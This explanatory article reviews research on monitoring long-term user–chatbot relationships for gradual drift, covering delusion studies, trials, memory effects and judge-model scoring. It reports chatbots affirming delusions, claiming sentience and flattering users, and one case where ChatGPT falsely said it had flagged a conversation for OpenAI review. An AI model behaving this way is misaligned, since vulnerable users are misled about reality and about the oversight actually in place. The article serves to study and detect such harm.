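# Monitoring long-running user relationships with AI for gradual behavioral drift

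## What is gradual drift in a relationship with an AI?

Gradual drift is a slow change, over many sessions, in how a person behaves with an AI system, in how the system behaves towards that person, or in both. The concern arose with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which some people talk to for months about their work, health and private troubles. Most of this use does no harm, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, describes a minority of users who develop delusions or reach a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Providers already screen messages for danger, but a gradual decline is hard to catch that way because each message can look ordinary.

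A turn is one message and the reply to it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the long-term effects of chatbots, defines a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot, so a user who closes the app at night and returns in the morning starts a second session. A score is a number that rates one session on one feature, such as how much the user depends on the AI or how much the AI endorses a delusion. A second language model, called the judge model, can assign scores. The baseline is the level and spread of scores that the provider compares later sessions with. An alarm occurs when the accumulated evidence of change crosses a set threshold. It is a false alarm if no harmful drift has occurred in that user or group.

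Suppose a user's weekly dependence score averages 2 out of 10, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone will produce a 3 or higher about one week in six, so nobody would act on a single such week. If each week were independent of the last, chance would produce ten such weeks in a row about once in a hundred million tries. Real weeks are not independent, since a bad month affects every conversation in it, so a run of ten is much more likely than that. Even so, the run provides information that no single week does.

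### The user, the AI and the loop between them

Changes in the user can include shifts in beliefs, dependence, isolation and intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct clinical condition, describes a typical case as beginning with innocuous everyday use, followed by a gradual spiral in which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. The article reports only an association, because nobody has established that the chatbot is the cause. Mitchell and colleagues also include a less noticeable change, the loss of skills that a person has handed over to the AI. These skills fade from lack of practice, and no individual session will show the decline.

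An AI's behavior towards a user can change even when the provider has not changed the model, because the context (the text the model reads before it replies) changes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without this context, and had a judge model rate how overly agreeable the advice was. A condensed profile of the user raised this agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect depends on the model.

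Safeguards can also weaken over long interactions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, giving an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's newest models stayed above 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

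Drift can also arise from a feedback loop, in which the user and the AI influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model included the user's effect on the AI, the AI's effect on the user, and the effect of each party's messages on their own later ones. Removing the AI's effect on the user made the fit significantly worse, which counts against the view that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed the same way without it.

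The user's influence on the chatbot halves in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on its own later messages takes two and a half turns to halve. Mehta and colleagues liken the chatbot to a flywheel. At those rates, one delusional message per turn builds the chatbot's influence on itself to about four times that of a single message, but builds the user's influence on the chatbot to only about 1.3 times.

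They also warn that the order of events is weak evidence of cause. Something outside the chat, such as lost sleep, could influence what both the user and the AI say, and the 19 people came largely from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. Still, a provider that scored only the user's messages would have missed the strongest of the four paths, and the AI's replies are the part of the loop that a provider can change directly.

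### How every message can pass

A moderation classifier is a program that sorts content into kinds of harm. OpenAI offers developers a free one, described in its guide *Moderation*. The classifier takes a standalone piece of text or an image and returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film receives 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags only violence. The developer can use the 0.38 later only if they store it.

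OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers dependence, isolation or delusion. Adding these would be of limited help. A user who writes that the chatbot understands her better than her sister does has written nothing alarming, and a classifier that flagged the remark would also flag many contented people. Drift would show in whether she makes such remarks more often than she did a few months earlier, and about whom.

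*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes gradual drift in a personal agent, an AI that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. No single request caused the drift. Over about two dozen turns, the user repeatedly asked the agent not to interrupt similar actions with extra checks, then asked it to do the same in other work. The agent saved this preference in its long-term memory file, where it continued to loosen the agent's behavior.

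The timing of a user's messages matters as well as their content. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who shows signs of depression ten times. Ten signs in a single conversation may reflect curiosity or an exploratory talk about the subject, but the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may indicate a more dangerous pattern, even though the amount of text is similar.

A classifier that reads one message at a time returns the same ten results whether the ten mentions occur in one session or across ten. A check that reads one session at a time does worse, because it evaluates the mentions together in the single-session case, which may be harmless, but separately in the ten-session case, which may not be. To distinguish the two cases, a provider needs a record that links sessions to the same user and keeps their dates. The example is hypothetical, and for a given person the single session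 could be the more serious case, since ten mentions in one night can be an emergency.

### End points and trajectories

Morrin finds a similar blind spot in the tests developers and researchers run on chatbots. Most grade a reply at a fixed end point, after one or a few turns. Newer ones tend to use five turns, which is long enough for some relational behavior to appear and short enough to annotate and repeat. But harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin compares the practice to an alcohol program that enrolls only people who are already visibly jaundiced.

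How a conversation unfolds can matter even when its ending looks fine. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) grouped simulated conversations by how their risk changed over time. Some were low-risk, some escalated gradually, some escalated early, and in some the risk rose and then fell. Grading only the last message would pass many of the conversations in that last group and miss what the user had read in the middle.

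Morrin therefore wants evaluators to score the whole dialogue turn by turn, record when a chatbot first steps in and whether it keeps doing so, and calibrate short tests against long, realistic ones. Morrin would keep end-point checks for acute hazards, because a request for a suicide method needs the right answer at once, whatever the trend.

The viewpoint also makes the harder claim that text alone can fail to reveal harm, which weighs against monitoring as much as against testing. Compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from other people can all develop without one unsafe sentence. Two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Scoring text repeatedly does not solve this problem, because the scores still depend on text alone. Morrin proposes asking people afterwards how certain they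 feel and how they slept, and linking users' health records to chats they have agreed to donate. A provider watching live sessions would ordinarily have neither those answers nor the health records.

### What memory carries over

Memory across sessions lets a chatbot's drift carry over from one session to the next. Without it, the user could still drift, but the chatbot would start afresh each time. ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024, at first for facts that users asked it to keep. The technology site Thurrott reports that a year later it could draw on all of a user's past chats, and that its newest version writes a summary of each user and updates it in the background.

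*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, calls one resulting fault "memory-induced sycophancy". The system is asked a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer, but its reply shifts towards the beliefs or traits it has stored about the user. This can happen even when the stored material is correct. In a test reported in *Memadapter* (2026), adding only accurate and relevant memories cut the models' accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of those shifted towards the memory. The questions came from benchmarks on memory failures, so the results don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

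*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory can also improve an assistant's answers. When the stored information was correct, memory systems corrected 72–87% of answers on a set of moral questions and 38–43% on a set of science questions. The experiments also varied how the assistant had behaved in earlier chats. With one memory system, Zep, later sycophancy on the moral questions was 24.8% if the assistant had supported the user's misconception and 15.7% if it had been critical.

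In Mehta and colleagues' model, a chatbot's influence on itself fades within a few turns, but a memory that preserves the chatbot's earlier stance could restore that influence weeks later. How often this happens in practice is unclear. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Change that is not harmful

People change over months whether or not they talk to an AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that their goals, personality and circumstances shift, which breaks the usual assumption that a user's preferences are fixed. Someone who comes to trust a chatbot will confide more in it. A new interest brings longer sessions and more excitement, and a bereavement can bring distress, late nights and a wish for comfort. Any of these changes can move a user's scores well away from the baseline.

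An alarm for the bereaved user would correctly detect a change, but it would still be a false alarm because no harmful drift took place. Statistics can be used to detect a change, but not to judge whether it is harmful.

OpenAI's 2025 account of sensitive conversations offers a usable test for dependence, which distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". A widow who talks to a chatbot every night would pass if she still has lunch with her sister on Sundays, but not if she has stopped answering the phone. The provider will know that she has stopped only if she mentions it.

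Changes in the chatbot's replies are another clue. Grief explains why a user writes more and sounds sadder, but not why the chatbot has begun to endorse claims it questioned in March. Even this sign needs careful interpretation. Mehta and colleagues note that software may easily mistake religious, fictional or joking statements for delusions, and they judge their own labels unfit for screening the public.

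### One user or many

A provider needs to notice when a particular person's sessions are changing. Separately, it needs to notice when sessions have changed across a group of users after a product change, such as a new model or memory feature.

OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Before the release, the company's offline tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare users who have the new version with users who do not, people seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI had compared groups of users, but it had measured the wrong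 thing over too short a time.

Tracking individual users and tracking the average across users detect different changes, so neither can replace the other. Suppose an update raises the AI's agreement score by a tenth of a standard deviation for everyone. That shift is too small to see in one person's sessions, but in an average over 10,000 users with one session each, it is ten times the random error, which shrinks to a hundredth of a standard deviation. If instead the score rises by three standard deviations for only one of those users, a drastic change, the average rises by 0.0003 standard deviations, which is too small to detect.

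The two tasks also allow different comparisons. The provider can withhold an update from randomly chosen users and attribute a lasting difference between the groups to the update. A single user has no control group, so the provider has to compare that person's recent sessions with their earlier ones, and much besides the AI may have changed in between.

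## What is the evidence that harm builds up over many sessions?

Researchers have studied this by reading the chat logs of a few people who came to serious harm, and by running trials in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers used a chatbot for days or weeks. Only the trials have a comparison group, and for good ethical reasons they include very little of the harm seen in the logs.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

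In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 users who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of mutual influence to the same group.

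The researchers defined 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model then read every message, along with the three before it, and marked which codes applied. It agreed with human readers on about 78% of a test sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas.

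Moore and colleagues then counted how many messages followed each message in a conversation. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after a non-romantic one. Claims of sentience by the chatbot were also associated with longer conversations.

The regression compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message at the halfway point always has half the conversation left, so comparing how much remains is close to comparing total length. The result is therefore that romance and claims of sentience tend to appear in long conversations. They may have made those conversations long, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have had more time to reach those topics. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

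The regression also doesn't track changes from one conversation to the next. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so a relationship that lasted months spanned many separate chats. The best evidence of what happened between chats comes from the researchers' own reading of the logs. Users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One user had the chatbot write a passage that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation and revised it over time. The user was doing by hand what a memory feature does automatically, and this let the delusion carry over into each new conversation. Another user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

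The model that Mehta and colleagues built is also limited to build-up within a conversation. Its strongest influence, that of the chatbot on itself, stayed correlated with its earlier level for 17 chatbot messages, so the build-up it shows lasts perhaps an evening, not months.

All 19 people had reported harm before anyone read their logs, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They did not code a comparison set of logs from contented users. Chatbots may well tell many people that their ideas are momentous without harming most of them. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes also apply to harmless chats, and they had no diagnoses for most of the people.

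### A month with ChatGPT

Over nearly a month of conversation in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books, as Adler (2025) notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

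Adler ran some of the conversations through open-source classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that these percentages come from one sample of 200 messages, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

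At rates this high, a provider would hardly need statistics for detecting slow change, because running the classifiers on a couple of dozen replies would have revealed the problem. The case is weaker as evidence of drift, because the percentages pool the whole sample. A chatbot that agreed with Brooks 85% of the time from the first day would produce the same figure as one that began by questioning him and gave way over three weeks. The figures also lack a comparison with other users. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update only weeks before, and if the classifiers would have flagged most replies to most people that spring, the 85% figure is less informative about Brooks's case in particular.

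In the transcripts, when Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. The replies therefore gave Brooks a false reason to think that someone was already reviewing the conversation.

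### Simulated users, ten turns at a time

Trying to give volunteers delusions would be unethical, but researchers can use a language model to simulate users instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model rated the chatbot's behavior at each turn from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

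The ratings rose during the conversations, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. A clustering algorithm sorted the conversations into the four types of trajectory described earlier. The same chatbots showed significantly less of the concerning behavior with simulated users who had no vulnerability. This suggests the chatbots were responding to something about the user, and that a provider cannot judge a model's safety from how it treats people who are well. Intervening early in an escalation also reduced the concerning behavior.

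The design probably accounts for part of the rise. The researchers instructed the simulated user to plan messages that were likely to bring out a safety failure, so a reply at turn eight may answer a far more provocative message than a reply at turn one. The design also works against a rise, because a conversation stopped once the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The late turns therefore come only from conversations with no earlier judged failure.

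The audit's conversations lasted at most ten turns, and none continued in a second session. It is therefore good evidence that risk can accumulate within a chat, but it doesn't show whether risk accumulates over months. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer versions generally scored better than the ones they replaced, except for xAI's Grok.

### A million and a half conversations, one at a time

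A provider can look for the same patterns in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. At the severe level, the potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

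Some of the individual patterns look like dependence that has already developed. One group of users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, returning immediately for each new line over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Privacy restrictions limited Anthropic's researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next or tell whether severe conversations were concentrated among a few users. Suppose that exactly one conversation in a thousand is severe and that everyone chats once a day. That rate could mean that every user has a severe conversation about once every three years, which would be a minor flaw in the product. It could also mean that one user in a thousand has a severe conversation every day while the rest have none,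 which would be an emergency for a small group of people whom the provider could find and help.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had submitted as feedback. This trend was measured across a changing pool of conversations, and different users may have started to send feedback, so it does not show that individual users got worse. The researchers do not settle on a cause. They did find that users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than the average conversation, so a provider that relied on low ratings to detect trouble would tend to miss them.

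### Trials that followed people for weeks

Researchers have to follow the same people to see change across sessions, and the largest trial to do so in detail lasted four weeks. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activations to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned each participant a setting.

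In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. The sadness participants felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study.

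Kirk and colleagues also assigned conversation topics at random, and the trial's clearest sign of build-up comes from comparing those topics. Participants who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on the AI more than those who debated British policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The gap in willingness to disclose grew from 4 points to 9. Because the topics were randomly assigned, differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain why the gaps widened.

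This is not necessarily harm. Someone with a personal problem has more use for advice than someone arguing about policy, so we would expect them to come to rely on it more. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health, which is not the same as finding damage.

Repetition also mattered in a five-day Google DeepMind trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's AI remembered nothing, another's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile based on a survey. Repeated exposure changed how close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. The type of personalization did affect what participants disclosed and how they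 received advice.

This means that a provider would not prevent users from growing attached by turning off memory. But the study randomized only personalization. Everyone had five sessions, so the effect of repetition has to be estimated by comparing people's later results with their earlier ones, and the topic also changed every day. Kirk and colleagues had a better comparison for estimating the effect of repetition, a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and came back a month later.

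Neither of these trials provides much evidence about life outside the chat. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured this in a three-week experiment with a representative American sample, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. This is closer to the harm a monitor would look for, because the change appears in the user's relationships and builds over weeks of pleasant conversations. When given a choice of AI styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

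People who already have an AI companion may transfer that relationship to a new system. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 such people talk to a generic chatbot once a week. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week. The study had no comparison group without companions, so it is unclear how much of this convergence came from habit and how much from ordinary familiarity. A new user's first few weeks may already be a period of rapid change, so they may be a poor baseline for monitoring.

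### Heavy use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or voice and to discuss personal or impersonal topics. In the updated report of the trial, these conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

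Fang and colleagues compared different kinds of chatbot use, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the first result doesn't show how use compares with no use. If all the kinds did equal harm, or equal good, the trial would have found no difference between them.

The second result does not prove harm, because the study did not randomly assign how much each person chatted. Even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a man whose partner moved out in the second week would probably be lonelier by the fourth, and he would probably chat more in the meantime. With enough participants like him, heavy use would be associated with loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start does not solve the problem, because his partner had not yet left. The association could even hide a benefit, just as people who take more painkillers tend to have worse headaches even though painkillers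 relieve them.

Following people for longer does not remove the difficulty. 404 Media describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 people, surveyed every quarter, that linked higher chatbot use with higher loneliness. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained use predicted lower well-being among the 439 users of social chatbots who completed a follow-up survey. People who interacted more intensively with the chatbot at the start were more likely to still be using it at follow-up. So even before the follow-up period began, people who would keep using a companion differed from those who would stop.

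Trials that compare a chatbot with something else avoid this problem, but their results conflict. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Only texting with a student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

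Sample size may explain much of the conflict. With about 100 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations. With 6,000 in each group, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05. The large trial could therefore detect a small average harm that the two small trials would probably miss. The small trials rule out a large average effect over two or three weeks, but they can't rule out a small one.

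### Taking the AI away

Researchers found a small effect when they took AI away from regular users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and paid them to stop using AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than companionship.

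Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. If giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. They also saw more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

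The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. The reduction in loneliness was also greater for people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes they spent on AI each day. These results are roughly what we would expect if a habit of using AI slowly displaces small contacts with other people. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in many ways, including how readily they go back to asking a colleague.

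The trial has weaknesses that could have produced an effect of this size. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group received an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 for the controls. In the main trial, 74% of the controls completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If the controls who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, abstinence would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got a similar estimate after reweighting the data to account for dropout, but this helps only to the extent that the characteristics they measured explain who left.

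Even so, this is the best causal evidence available on long-standing users. It covers a slight average change in loneliness, not delusions.

### Interactions, outcomes and causes

The studies differ in what they followed, for how long, and in what they left to chance.

| Source | Covers | Longest span | Assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users who reported harm | Months | Nothing |
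| Adler | One user | Nearly a month | Nothing |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | 810 simulated conversations | 10 turns | Nothing |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | One transcript | Nothing |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people | 5 days | Type of personalization |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory |
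| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Text or voice, topic |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people | 5 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI |

The strongest evidence is about the conversations themselves. Chatbots affirm delusions at length in some real conversations, and their behavior can worsen within a single conversation. Trials also support modest changes in users' attachment, reliance and social life over weeks, and randomized comparisons support a causal link for some of these changes. The evidence of severe outcomes comes from people whom researchers found because they had been harmed, and none of it comes from randomized comparisons.

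A few more trials of the same kind will not close this last gap. Suppose a chatbot causes a severe crisis in one user in a thousand over a month. A month-long trial with 2,000 chatbot users would have two such cases on average, and a comparison group might well have one or two from other causes. The average well-being score would barely change. Checking subgroups might reveal the harm, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that such analyses can give unreliable findings unless they are well designed.

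One user's logs also can't show whether the assistant caused the harm. Li and colleagues note that when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. A monitor would record the same rising scores in each case. It could still be right to offer help, since a person who is becoming isolated may need it whatever the cause.

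A large provider could test causation better than any outside researcher because it can randomly assign a safeguard among its own users. With 100,000 people in each group and the same rate of one crisis per thousand people, it would expect about 100 cases in the group without the safeguard. If the safeguard halved the rate, the difference between the groups would be far larger than chance would normally produce. The provider would first need a way to identify the cases.

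## What can a provider measure in each session?

To track drift, a provider has to record a dated number for each session. It already has the text of every conversation and the time of every message, so it can compute the number from what the user writes, what the AI replies, or when and how long they talk. It can also use the user's answers to a short questionnaire.

The provider first has to decide where each session begins and ends. Timestamps are a better guide than chat threads, because a user can return to one thread for weeks or open five in an evening. The provider could, for example, start a new session after any gap of more than an hour. It should also store the user's local time, because a server on Greenwich time would record 1 a.m. in Perth as 5 p.m.

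### What users write, and when

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 766 people with their answers to the PHQ-8, which asks about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The 195 people who scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms, showed sustained self-blame or hopelessness in 2.0% of their conversations, compared with 0.7% for everyone else.

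Such differences between averages are of little use for identifying individuals. The best model for predicting a person's group from language alone had an AUROC of 0.591. Given one person from each group, it would rank the person with more symptoms higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% had scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of the whole sample. It also missed about half of the people who had scored that high. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this is too weak to justify silent screening.

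The test by Sehgal and colleagues compares people with one another, whereas a monitor for drift compares a person with their own past. A reserved man may never write like the average depressed user, but his writing may still have changed since the spring. The study measured symptoms only once, so it can't show whether comparing people with their own past works better. However, they suggest pointing a user to help only when disclosure is unusually high for that user.

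Time of day distinguished people with more symptoms from the others about as well as the topic of conversation did. People with more symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. That gap is 0.36 standard deviations, the same as the gap in how often the two groups talked about mental health, and a provider can measure it without reading the conversations. The number of conversations hardly differed, with medians of 101 and 106.

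Length of use may be more informative. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found that total time spent using the chatbot predicted emotional engagement with it better than any other factor examined. But long or late-night use can have ordinary explanations, such as a novelist's deadline or a nurse's night shifts, so usage data can help a provider decide where to look but can't identify what is wrong.

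### Asking the user

Questionnaires can cover life outside the chat, such as whether someone sleeps badly or has stopped seeing friends. People can also fill them in while using a chatbot as they normally would. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tracked how people's daily functioning changed over their first four weeks with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and compared those changes with how much each person used it.

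Getting survey answers from the right people is difficult. Phang and colleagues offered ChatGPT users an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses. Answering was voluntary, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice feature they studied had started out on phones. Only about 400 people both answered and had enough English conversations to compare with their answers. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of emotional engagement, which is some evidence that the text scores measure something real.

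Questionnaires are also poor at showing when a change happened. The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, so answers given a week apart describe some of the same days. Very short questionnaires can also miss people who have had suicidal thoughts. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 participants answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, but 46 of them reported in follow-up questions that they had thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". Suicidal thoughts were very common in this sample, so the proportion would differ among ordinary users, but a single "no" is still weak evidence that a user has had no such thoughts.

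### How a judge model scores a message

Text is the only one of these sources that needs interpretation before it becomes a number. Moore and colleagues wrote a description of each of their 28 codes, with exclusions and up to 12 examples of messages that did or did not match. The code on isolation covers "No one understands me" but excludes "I work remotely" and mentions of having felt isolated in the past.

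For each message, the researchers required the judge model to output a reason for its decision, the words that supported it and a rating from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unambiguously present). They counted most codes as present at a rating of 7 or more. For codes about suicide and violence, and a few others, they required at least 9, which produces fewer false positives but misses more real cases.

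A cutoff discards information useful for detecting drift. If the ratings of a chatbot's replies rise from 2 to 6 over several months, a cutoff of 7 turns all of them into "no". A provider could also keep the original ratings, but Moore and colleagues' agreement figures are for the yes-or-no answers.

To check those answers, people labeled 560 of the same messages, and the judge agreed with the majority of them on 77.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

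κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge answered yes for 299 messages and the human majority for 191. If their answers had been unrelated, both would have said yes to about 18% of the messages and no to about 31%, so chance agreement is about 49%. Their actual agreement was 29 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of 0.566. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

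Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.613 among the humans. The judge agreed with people nearly as consistently as they agreed with one another, though the comparison slightly favors the judge because it was compared with the majority of three readers, which is more stable than any one reader's rating.

Raw agreement can be high even when kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as counselors, a judge model agreed with human experts on 78–87% of ratings, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. If two raters each called 90% of dialogues harmful at random, they would agree 82% of the time.

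Kappa also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false positives or missed cases. Moore and colleagues' judge produced 116 false positives and missed 8 real cases. Half of the test messages were ones it had already flagged, so the 280 that the researchers drew at random are a better guide to everyday performance. The judge flagged 49 of these, and people agreed with 19 of those flags. These messages still came from people with delusions. Real cases would be rarer among ordinary users, so an even smaller share of the flags would probably be right.

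Some codes are much easier to apply than others. Kappa was about 0.9 for the chatbot's expressions of romantic interest and for its claims of sentience, but 0.24 for attributing grand significance to the user. The judge flagged 13 of the 20 test messages for that last code, and people agreed with 4 of those. Twenty messages is a small test, but the estimate that chatbots did this in 37.5% of their messages depends on this code and may be much too high.

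A judge can also rate a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues had a judge rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of seven features, and a person checked 350 of these ratings. One of their two accuracy measures counts a rating as correct even if it is off by one level. This is lenient on a four-level scale, since a judge that always answered "mild" would be marked wrong only on the severe cases.

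### Scoring only the AI's replies

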